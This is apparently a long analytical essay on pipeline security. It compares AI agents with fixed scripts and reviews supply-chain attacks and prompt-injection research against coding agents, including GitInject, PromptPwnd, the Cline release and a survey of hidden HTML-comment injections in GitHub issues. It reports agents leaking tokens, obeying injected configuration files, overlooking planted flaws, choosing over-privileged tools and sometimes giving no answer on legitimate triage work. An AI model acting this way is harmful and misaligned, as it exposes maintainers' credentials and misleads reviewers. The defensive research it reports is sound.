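An agent is hardly more dangerous than a script when its tools allow only what the script's commands allow. If an agent's only tool adds one of five labels to the current issue, a manipulated agent can choose the wrong label, but so can a manipulated labelling script. GitHub supports such limits and explains how to restrict an agent's reading tools to issues and pull requests in the current repository.

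However, the number of tools is a poor guide to the danger. The agent in GitLost needed only to read files and post a comment. These two abilities were dangerous because the agent could choose which repository to read and what to write. A script that used the same two functions would normally have had the repository's name and the form of the reply hard-coded.

Agents also tend to use stronger tools than they need. In another of Goel's scenarios, the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent behaved unsafely in four of ten runs, typically by using the command line instead. Parkinson and colleagues cite a larger test of 544 scenarios, where 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time even though a weaker one was enough. A short list of tools is therefore useful, but maintainers can't count on an agent to choose the weaker tools from a longer list.

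Another objection is that an agent can refuse. A release script publishes whatever the maintainers have merged, including a malicious change they overlooked, while a model that reads the change first might recognise the problem and stop. Where the fixed commands are already dangerous, an agent that can only stop the job could reduce the expected loss. The objection is weaker for an agent that replaces a labelling script, because the script could not have carried out a harmful request.

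Refusals make misuse in place less likely but don't limit the damage if the agent complies. When the agent refused, Levi kept changing the wording until it complied. If an agent refuses 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the chance, but maintainers may notice a series of strange issues and block the account, which lowers it.

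In the invented example, the script's expected loss from misuse in place was $25 a year. For the agent with the broad token to match that, its chance of misuse would have to be 0.025% a year, or one incident every 4,000 years on average. Without safeguards, Goel's agent followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs. Newer models may follow such instructions much less often, but they would have to be extremely reliable to justify letting the agent keep the broad token.

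The strongest objection to this contrast is that fixed scripts also run code from elsewhere. A test job may install hundreds of packages that the job's maintainers have never read, and if one is malicious, its code runs with the job's access. The second premise then no longer applies, because it covers only automation that nobody has tampered with. The malicious code can use every permission of the token, including those the script never needed, or copy the token. GitGuardian points out that the attackers in the Shai-Hulud 2 campaign did not need to manipulate an agent, because the credentials on the infected machines were valuable enough.

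An agent's job usually installs packages too, so it is as exposed to malicious code as the script, and it is also exposed to malicious text. This added exposure matters less when theft is already likely. If the chance of theft in the example were 20% for both jobs, theft would cost $40,000 a year with either, and the agent's $10,000 from misuse in place would increase the total by only about a quarter. A project in that position would gain more from protecting its token against malicious packages than from replacing its agent with a script.

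## Compromised dependencies

Installing a package usually runs some of its code, so a malicious package can steal a token. Pipeline actions, editor extensions and other outside software that a project relies on carry the same risk. All of these are dependencies, and anyone who controls a dependency's next release can run code on the machines that install it.

### From an update to a stolen token

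Packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, can include install scripts, commands that run on the user's machine during installation. Package authors use them for ordinary purposes, such as compiling a component for the machine's processor. The scripts run before the project uses the package, so a job that only checks the documentation's spelling still runs them if its setup step installs the project's packages. Blocking install scripts helps, but a test job will normally load the package and run its code anyway.

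A project may list 20 packages and install several hundred, because each package has dependencies of its own, so nobody on the project chose most of them. Projects also commonly accept a range of versions to get bug fixes automatically, and a malicious release within that range is installed automatically too. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, keeps new releases out until somebody updates it.

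Actions have a similar weakness. A workflow identifies an action by its repository and usually a tag such as "v4". The action's owner can move the tag to different code, and so can anyone with a stolen token that allows it. Every workflow that uses the tag then runs the new code, even if its file hasn't changed. Attackers moved tags this way in the tj-actions compromise of March 2025. A workflow can instead identify the action by a commit hash, which Git computes from the code and nobody can reassign.

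Editor extensions run on developers' machines, which often hold tokens that grant write access to a pipeline's code. Visual Studio Code updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off, and an extension can generally do whatever the user can.

Once malicious code is running, it seldom has to break into anything else to find secrets. Operating systems mostly grant access by user account, so an install script can read any file that the developer or job running it can read. GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) describes one such program, which searched environment variables and the configuration files of npm and GitHub's command-line tool. The program also copied the private keys that developers use to log in to servers, and queried the internal address where programs on a cloud machine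 get temporary credentials.

Fixed automation is as exposed to compromised dependencies as an agent is, because its install command, though fixed, runs whatever code the dependencies contain.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool for large JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions on npm, and these versions stayed available for four to five hours. The attackers had obtained a publishing token through a workflow that pasted pull request titles into a command.

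The install script first collected GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables by ordinary means. If the victim had a command-line AI assistant (Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q), the script then started it with permission prompts switched off and asked it to list files that might hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script uploaded what it found to a public repository it created in the victim's GitHub account. GitGuardian later counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories.

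In the Nx attack, the malware used the assistants as a flexible search tool that was already on the machine and had the user's permissions. But the theft didn't depend on them, because some assistants refused the request, many machines had none, and the script collected the most useful tokens itself.

### Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025

Three months later, a larger campaign, Shai-Hulud 2.0, spread without using an AI assistant. It was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It used stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of its victims' packages, which then infected the people who installed them. Cabra's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* dates its discovery to 24 November 2025.

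According to Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, the malware ran from a script that npm executes just before installing a package. It searched for secrets with TruffleHog, a legitimate open-source scanner that recognises more than 800 kinds. If it found GitHub credentials, it published the results in a new public repository in the victim's account. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* reports that the malware also used earlier victims' accounts to publish later victims' data, so a repository's owner did not always own the secrets in it.

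The worm also spread through editor extensions. The attackers stole the AsyncAPI project's key for Open VSX, an extension registry, and Wiz has reported confirmed infections from a compromised AsyncAPI extension.

The scanner's output contained 8.3 million occurrences of 339,000 unique apparent secrets. Many were false alarms, including a large number from one of the malware's own components. GitGuardian filtered the output, also scanned the captured environment variables, and found 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets. The number of unique secrets is a better guide to how many credentials victims had to replace.

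As noted earlier, 59% of the infected machines were runners. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports a different analysis, of 24,000 files of environment data, in which 23% of the files came from developers' machines and the rest from runners and similar systems. The first analysis counts machines and the second counts files, but pipelines account for the majority in both.

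Cabra's company, Entro, which sells credential security, linked the data to 1,195 organisations. It found that some cloud and pipeline credentials still worked more than 72 hours after the campaign became public.

### TanStack, Nx Console and GitHub, May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attacker did not steal a stored npm token, since TanStack used trusted publishing, which replaces that token with an OpenID Connect exchange.

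traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of the account by TanStack's Tanner Linsley, explains how the attacker got into the release job. TanStack had a `pull_request_target` workflow that built outsiders' code to measure its size. The workflow's author had expected that this code might be hostile, so the job that built it was meant to have only read permission, and a separate job posted the results.

This separation failed because the build and release jobs shared a cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that later jobs can start faster. Jobs save to the cache with an internal token that the workflow's permission settings don't limit. The attacker's code altered the packages in the build job, which then saved them where the release job would load them. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the changes from the pull request and closed it.

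Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered packages, and the attacker's code ran. The code used a script from the tj-actions attack to read the job's identity token from the runner's memory, and published directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests.

The malware used the identity token inside the job, so this was misuse in place, and the maintainers had written the job's commands in advance. The token's short lifetime didn't prevent the misuse because the malware needed it only for a moment. InfoQ notes that a compromised workflow can obtain publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository, which is how one job could affect 42 packages.

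An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first upload. But npm generally doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm to remove most of the files. People could still install the malicious versions in the meantime.

One developer who received the malicious version was a contributor to Nx, who installed packages for an unrelated project at 20:43 UTC that evening. Hsu reports in *Postmortem*, the Nx team's account, that the version was then 77 minutes old. The project was set to refuse any version less than seven days old, but it also specified an older release of its package installer, pnpm, which didn't support the setting and ignored it without a warning.

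The malware took the token that GitHub's command-line tool had stored on the contributor's computer. Within 50 seconds of the installation, the attacker used the token to add a workflow designed to send out the Nx organisation's secrets. Hsu could not determine whether the malware read the token from a file, got it through the tool or took it from memory, but any program running under the contributor's account could have tried all three methods.

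On 18 May at 12:30 UTC, the attacker released version 18.95.0 of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code with about 2.2 million installs. Any core contributor could publish the extension without a second person's approval. Microsoft's marketplace attributed the upload to the compromised contributor, but Hsu does not identify the credential that authorised it. The last recorded use of the stolen GitHub token was two and a half days earlier. The attacker had been able to run workflows in Nx's repositories and may have obtained a publishing credential that way.

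The malicious version was available for about 17 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and 36 minutes on Open VSX. Microsoft counted 28 installs and Open VSX counted 41 downloads. Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations, but this is not a count of victims, because an activation is recorded each time the extension starts in an editor and one user can cause several. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates, which would be a large omission for software that updates itself.

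On 19 May, GitHub disclosed that attackers had copied about 3,800 of its internal repositories after compromising an employee's device through a poisoned extension, according to *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026). Help Net Security reports that GitHub's chief information security officer later identified the extension as Nx Console.

The chain ran through these credentials:

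| Time (UTC) | Credential | Where it was | How the attacker used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May, 11:29 | Internal cache token | TanStack's build job | To save altered packages for the release job |
| 11 May, 19:20 | Short-lived identity token | Memory of TanStack's release runner | To publish malicious packages on npm |
| 11 May, 20:43 | GitHub command-line token | Nx contributor's computer | To change code and run workflows at Nx |
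| 18 May, 12:30 | Unidentified publishing credential | Possibly Nx's pipeline | To release the malicious Nx Console |
| By 19 May | Unidentified credentials | GitHub employee's computer | To copy about 3,800 repositories |

Hsu argues that the attack on Nx Console required four conditions: the TanStack compromise, the ignored setting, the readable token and the release process that needed only one person. That is true of this route, but the TanStack packages had other victims, including Grafana Labs, which lost source code after it missed one token during rotation.

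None of the published accounts mentions an AI agent taking part in any of these steps, but the attacker listed the author of the malicious TanStack commit as "claude", with an invented GitHub address. The attacker may have done this to make the commit look like routine work by a coding assistant.

### Packages chosen by agents

An agent with a command line can install packages that are not in the project's lockfile. If a test fails because a component is missing, the agent may install a package that seems to provide it and rerun the test. Models also sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker who registers such a name in advance controls the code the agent gets if it installs that package.

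When an agent installs an unfamiliar package while it works, the package's install script runs with access to the job's token. Maintainers may reject the package when they review the agent's pull request, but by then the script has already run. Review happens early enough when a person proposes a new dependency by editing a file, provided that no job with secrets installs it before a maintainer has looked.

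Agents may also install packages more often. Suppose a malicious version is available for three hours and a project accepts new versions automatically. A developer who installs packages once a week, at a random time, has about a 2% chance of installing it (3 of the week's 168 hours). A job that makes a fresh installation every hour is certain to install it. The risk comes from installing new versions frequently, whether an agent or a scheduled script does it, so agents add to the risk only if they install more often or bypass the lockfile.

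### Skills and tool servers

Agents also have dependencies that scripts don't, such as skills and tool servers. A skill is a folder of instructions in ordinary language, often with scripts that carry them out. The agent loads the instructions into its context, the text that the model works from, and runs the scripts when a task requires them. A tool server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as database queries, and may hold its own credentials. Installing either one means trusting its author, as installing a package does. A skill can also do harm through its instructions alone.

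Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for skills that expose credentials. They drew a 10% random sample from the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, as of 12 February 2026. They then narrowed it down in stages:

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Text or code contains words or patterns associated with credentials | 8,679 |
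| Closer analysis finds possible unsafe handling | 3,156 |
| Suspicious behaviour in a test run | 1,427 |
| Reviewers confirm a leak | 520 |

The researchers tested one skill at a time by giving it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an isolated container. They planted fake credentials in places where a pipeline job would also keep real ones, such as environment variables and configuration files. Each carried a marker that identified the skill, so the researchers could trace any leak. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions in the content it processed. A skill went to human review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.

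Three reviewers compared each skill's behavior with its description. They judged 907 of the 1,427 skills harmless, often because the skill had sent a credential to the service it was meant for. The other 520, or 3.1% of the full sample, leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 through malicious code. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its code sent the user's credentials to an attacker.

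Careless skills accounted for 1,371 separate problems, and 1,007 of these (73.5%) came from printed output. Developers often print a token while testing a program and forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the developer's screen or in a log. An agent's software also adds printed output to the model's context, so someone may later prompt the agent to output the token.

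Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leaked credentials during normal execution. That figure probably overstates the immediate danger. By their classification, 237 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and needed hostile text to be counted as leaking. A token in the model's context has also not yet reached an attacker. The researchers found 68 skills that sent credentials to an attacker.

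They also found signs of AI assistance in the development history of 72% of the 107 skills with a hardcoded credential, and suggest that coding assistants spread this practice. They don't give the same share for skills without hardcoded credentials. If it is also about 72%, the figure doesn't support their suggestion.

The study may also have missed leaks because its early filters discarded skills that used unusual terms, each test run lasted at most two minutes, and the detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript. The marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the code. Copies of some of those credentials remained in more than 50 forks, because deleting a credential from the original repository does not remove it from forks.

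If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace held about 830 malicious skills. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, about a third of the sample's rate. Neither figure measures how many people or pipelines had installed the malicious skills.

### Whether agents make the risk worse

*TanStack NPM Compromise*, a newsletter commentary on the May attack, claims that AI-assisted coding is making supply-chain attacks worse because AI tools confidently suggest packages to install. It offers no data, and the three large incidents give the claim little direct support. Shai-Hulud 2.0 used an ordinary scanner, the TanStack malware searched a list of known places, and the Nx malware used AI assistants only to extend a search already under way. The malicious release of the coding assistant Cline is a possible exception, since the attacker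 appears to have reached the publishing token through an agent.

These cases show that malware doesn't need an agent once it is running, but they provide much less evidence about how it was installed. A registry's download records don't show whether a person, a script or a model entered the install command, and reports on the attacks focus on what the malware did afterwards. Agents could have started many of the infected installations without anyone noticing.

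For a project that runs an agent, the number of installations and the choice of packages affect the chance of theft. The invented estimate for the labelling script assumed that replacing the script with an agent would double that chance. An agent that installs only from the lockfile and loads no outside skills might barely increase it, while one that installs whatever it finds could more than double it.

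## Instructions injected through external content

A malicious package has to run on a machine before it can take a token. An attacker who targets an agent may need only text, because the agent already has tools that read files, run commands and post replies. A theft by prompt injection takes four steps:

1. A stranger writes instructions where the agent will find them, such as in an issue, a comment or a file in a pull request.
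2. The agent reads the text and the model follows the instructions.
3. One of the agent's tools touches a credential, for example by opening the file that contains it.
4. An outlet carries the credential to the stranger. A public comment is enough, and a job log or a network connection can also serve.

Removing any step stops the theft. An agent can't receive strangers' instructions if it never reads their text, can't leak credentials if its job holds none, and can't send out what it finds if it can neither post nor reach the network. Isbarov and colleagues cite a similar rule from the software developer Simon Willison, who uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. GitLost followed the same steps, but with a private file instead of a credential.

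### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

An agent can leak credentials through an ordinary tool, as Aikido showed in December 2025. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes an attack on the workflow that sorted new issues for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Aikido's researchers ran it in a private copy of the repository with test credentials. The agent could use only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Its job had access to a key for Google's AI service, a Google Cloud token and the job's GitHub token.

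The researchers filed an issue about a broken login button and added text disguised as part of the agent's own instructions. The agent then replaced the issue's description with two of the credentials. In a public repository, anyone could have read them.

The workflow passed the issue's title and body to the job as environment variables, a precaution that keeps a shell from treating the text as part of a command. A model receives the same words either way, so the precaution did nothing against prompt injection.

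Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido found the same pattern in workflows that used Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, and says it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it does not name. By default, the Claude and Codex components run only for people who can already write to the repository, which largely removes the first step of the attack. Maintainers can turn this restriction off, and have a reason to if they want an agent to answer the public.

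In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published a related attack, Comment and Control, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against all three products. The attack placed instructions in pull request titles, issue text, and comments that GitHub does not display.

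Both demonstrations came from people who were looking for failures and reported the ones they found. The demonstrations show that the path works with several vendors' agents, but not how reliably it works or which conditions matter.

### Live attacks with GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test those conditions on GitHub itself. For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository and adds the workflow under test, some source files and any secrets the workflow needs. It then opens an issue or pull request containing the attack, and GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any project. GitInject then checks the result through GitHub's API, for example by looking for a token in a comment, and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository they attacked.

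The researchers tested five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. They took the workflows from the vendors' published examples and made one change, switching the Gemini workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so that pull requests from forks would start a job with access to secrets.

Eleven attack scenarios, each aimed at the workflows it suited, gave 23 combinations. In this table, a combination counts as a success if the attack worked against at least one of the models tested:

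| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a code reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Learn which private repositories exist | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's AI bill | 4 | 4 |

The researchers ran each attack five times against each model they tried it on. On GitHub, all five runs always gave the same result.

An attack that runs up the agent's usage bill worked against every workflow tested, but it doesn't involve credentials. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's maximum length and gets the agent to write a very long reply, which cost about $1.11 per pull request in the Claude workflow. An attack that searches for private repositories succeeded only against the Cline workflow, which ran OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model. An issue disguised as a request for diagnostics led the agent to list the owner's private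 repositories in its reply.

### Pull request text and trusted configuration files

Most of the successful thefts, and all the most reliable ones, depended on the project file that contains standing instructions for a coding agent (`CLAUDE.md` for Claude, `AGENTS.md` for Codex and `GEMINI.md` for Gemini). Maintainers use these files to explain how to run the tests or which coding style to follow. The agent's software loads the file before the model sees the pull request and presents it as guidance from the operator. Anthropic's component includes an instruction to "always read and follow" the file.

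A review job, however, usually starts by copying the contributor's version of the project onto the runner. If the contributor has added or changed the instruction file, the reviewing agent takes its instructions from the contributor before anyone has approved or merged the file.

A request for a token looks out of place in a pull request's description, and recent models mostly refuse it. But the operator has told the model to follow instructions in the configuration file, and the model can't tell whether the project's owner or a stranger put the same request there.

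The researchers isolated this difference with the key that Gemini CLI uses to reach Google's AI service. Gemini CLI hides the key from the commands it starts, but a command can still recover it from the running program. The researchers put the same instruction to recover the key in the pull request's description and in `GEMINI.md`. With each of three Gemini models, the instruction failed in all five runs when it was in the description and succeeded in all five when it was in `GEMINI.md`.

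Another attack used a `CLAUDE.md` file to change the agent's judgment. The pull request added a security module that checked secret tokens with an ordinary comparison, which stops at the first wrong character. An attacker can therefore work out the token piece by piece by measuring how long the comparison takes. The pull request also added the `CLAUDE.md` file, which claimed that a separate team reviewed this kind of code. Claude reported the flaw only when the researchers removed the file.

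This is misuse in place, and it needs only the first two steps of the path. No credential moves, and the agent runs no suspicious command. The harm comes later, if a maintainer merges the code because the review found nothing wrong.

Isbarov and colleagues compared nine models. The first column of results covers attempts at theft, manipulation and discovery through pull request or issue text. The second covers one attempt at theft and one at manipulation, both through a configuration file. Neither column includes the billing attack.

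| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
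| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted everything in the first column, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks. These were the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google's newest model in the test followed both files, and two attacks per model are too few to establish that newer models are more resistant. The experiment also can't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted because of their training, their general ability or the instructions their vendors gave them.

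The attack also works outside GitHub. The researchers tried two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on an agent that reviews pull requests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The configuration file attack succeeded in all five runs on each platform. On Hugging Face, the attack using plain pull request text also stole the token in all five runs, although the same text had failed on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a user's text from its operator's instructions, but they did not confirm this.

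The value of a stolen credential depends on the event that started the job. Under `pull_request`, a fork's job gets a read-only token, which is of little use to a thief. Under `pull_request_target`, the job can also hold an AI provider's key, which normally works until someone revokes it. Isbarov and colleagues call `pull_request_target` the natural choice for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work, because an agent needs its own key to run. GitHub's default block on this event in public repositories will therefore make the more damaging setup harder to create by accident.

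### Simulated tests and small samples

Researchers usually test agents against prompt injection in a simulation, where a program intercepts each tool call and returns an invented answer. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the attacks worked on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of them, and the other two benchmarks missed all fourteen.

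The simulations missed these attacks because they lacked the real runner's contents. A model might follow the attacker's instruction and open the file where the checkout step had stored the job's token. The simulated file was empty, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack, but the real file would have contained the token. Conversely, AgentDojo predicted success for eight attacks that GitHub's restrictions or the agent's sandbox stopped.

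InjecAgent and ToolEmu still agreed with the live results in almost 80% of cases, more often than AgentDojo did, because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did. A team that chose a benchmark by overall accuracy would therefore have picked one that detected none of the successful attacks. None of the three benchmarks was designed for pipelines, so this comparison does not reflect on their value for other uses.

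Live testing can also rule out an attack that looks convincing. In one candidate attack, a failing test printed instructions into a job log, and a repair agent read them and moved a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the repair job never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information the workflow checks for.

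Five runs can easily miss an attack that fails most of the time. The researchers calculate that zero successes in five runs is consistent with a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and five successes with a rate as low as 56.6%. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the model would then appear resistant in the table, even though an attacker who kept trying would probably get through.

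The researchers partly addressed this by having another model reword two of the attacks ten times each. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, all the reworded configuration files succeeded and all the reworded pull request texts failed. At least for that model, the gap between the two channels is therefore unlikely to depend on a particular wording. The test doesn't show that pull request text is safe, because the rewordings were not adjusted after earlier refusals, as a persistent attacker's would be.

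### The Cline release

Cline's own pipeline is the best-documented case where a real attacker seems to have taken this route. Developers use Cline as an editor extension or a command-line program, and the company had celebrated five million installs.

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues. According to *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent had command-line access. The workflow inserted the issue's title into the model's prompt. The workflow's GitHub token could read the code and write to issues, but could not change code or publish a release.

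Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 and 18 January and on 7 February but got no answer about the flaw. On 9 February he published the details in *Clinejection*. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began rotating its credentials.

Khan had tested the first stage in his own copy of the repository. The test used an issue title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction to install a helper package. Claude installed the package in every attempt. The package's install script contained the attacker's code and ran before Claude could inspect it.

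That code would have run in a job with little to steal except the key for Anthropic's service. Cline kept its publishing tokens in a different job, which released a new test version every night. The two jobs shared GitHub's cache, which an attacker also used against TanStack three months later. Every workflow on a repository's main branch can read and write this cache, even if the workflow's file never mentions caching.

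A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes old entries when the cache is full. Since November 2025, it has done this immediately instead of once a day. Code in the triage job could therefore fill the cache to force out the packages the nightly job expected, then save altered ones in their place. At about 2:00 UTC, the nightly job would load the altered packages and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

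The four steps could therefore be split across two jobs. The agent's job supplied the stranger's text and the tool that acted on it, and the nightly job supplied the credentials and a network connection to send them out.

The tokens meant for nightly test releases could also publish production releases to every user. The two registries for editor extensions tie a token to a publisher, and Cline released its test and production extensions under the same publisher. On npm, both versions of the command-line program used the same package name.

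Cline replaced the tokens for the extension registries, but on npm it deleted the wrong token. Staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed token still worked.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and for Open VSX, one of the two extension registries. He passed the claim on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing credential and found no unauthorised releases.

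At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to Likhith (2026). At 11:23 a.m., Cline published a clean version, deprecated the bad one and revoked the right token. By then, the bad release had been live for about eight hours, and users had downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

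The damage was small because the attacker chose a harmless package. The same install script could have run a credential stealer on each of those machines. The editor extension, which has far more users, was not compromised because Cline had rotated its tokens correctly.

Cline had already set up trusted publishing, according to Plate (2026) of the security company Endor Labs. The attacker bypassed it using the old long-lived token. In The Hacker News (2026), Plate advised maintainers to turn on trusted publishing and also disable publishing with traditional tokens. Cline has since done this and no longer keeps a long-lived npm token.

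### Confirmed and inferred parts of the Cline theft

Cline confirms that its workflow was vulnerable, that an exposed npm token remained active and that someone used it to publish the release. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. Khan's test showed that an issue title could make the agent run an outsider's code.

The claim that the thief obtained the token through the agent is an inference. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have moved from the triage job to the nightly job, but does not state that anyone did. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the route only as reported.

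The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructed part of the sequence from public GitHub activity records. On 28 January, an account called "glthub-actions", which closely resembles a name that GitHub's own automation uses, copied Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue containing a prompt injection. Within about five minutes it closed the issue and retitled it "user error".

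Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the pattern as a trace of Cacheract, a tool he had written and published to demonstrate cache attacks. He concluded that someone had probably altered Cline's cache and thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in, though he could not be sure.

An injection attempt, signs of an altered cache, a claim to hold working tokens and an unauthorised release occurred in that order within three weeks. No published log shows that the agent obeyed that particular issue or that the token left the nightly job. The token may have been obtained by another route, and the person who sent the email may not have published the release. Nobody has publicly identified either person.

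### How often attackers try it

Cline's case is one incident, and GitInject's attacks came from researchers. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for injection attempts in ordinary GitHub activity. Their November study covers about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026 and a partial archive going back to August 2025.

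Researchers searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. They found nearly all of it in HTML comments, which web pages don't display. A maintainer may see an ordinary bug report while the triage agent reads the same report with extra instructions.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text after the researchers had filtered out routine markers from known bots. Two AI models narrowed these down to 13,141. Of those, 7,890 contained only text from the projects' own templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281 that addressed an AI agent:

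| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings |
|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as its language or tone | 374 |
| Restricting outside agents or exposing them | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 |

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. They had three aims, and the last column shows how many worked when the researchers later replayed them against GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast OpenAI model:

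| Aim of the attack | Attacks found | Followed by GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | 4 |
| Hijack the agent for another task | 16 | 0 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 4 |

Eleven of the 16 hijacking attempts came from one account on one day. The account asked any agent that worked on its issues to promote its repositories first. The forgeries were meant to get a triage agent to approve an issue or change its labels.

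One of the attempted thefts shows how an attacker can plan all four steps. In July 2026, someone filed a plausible bug report in the Gemini CLI repository, which Aikido had tested. A hidden comment addressed the agent that looks for duplicate issues and named the command-line tool it had. It told the agent to encode the job's token and store it under a name that resembled the agent's normal output. A later part of the workflow might then have printed or posted the token. The encoding would have kept GitHub from recognising the token and masking it in the log.

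Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five models. Each model received the issue or pull request, a short description of its job and four imitation tools, and the researchers recorded which actions it requested. An attack counted as a success only if the model requested the attacker's action with the hidden text present and did not request it without that text. GPT-5.6 Luna complied with eight attacks, one of them only in part. GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 complied with none.

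Some of that resistance would also have left the legitimate work undone, because Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet 5.5 returned none for 16. A few of these refusals continued after the researchers removed the hidden text.

The replay is more reassuring than GitInject's results, partly because it tested newer models and partly because it tested an easier case. Nobody adjusted the texts after a refusal, and they appeared only in issues and pull request descriptions, where most of GitInject's models also resisted injection, never in a trusted configuration file. Each model gave one response with simulated tools, so the replay has the same weakness as the simulated benchmarks. The one failure still matters, even though the model was small, because projects tend to choose small, cheap models for agents that run on every new issue.

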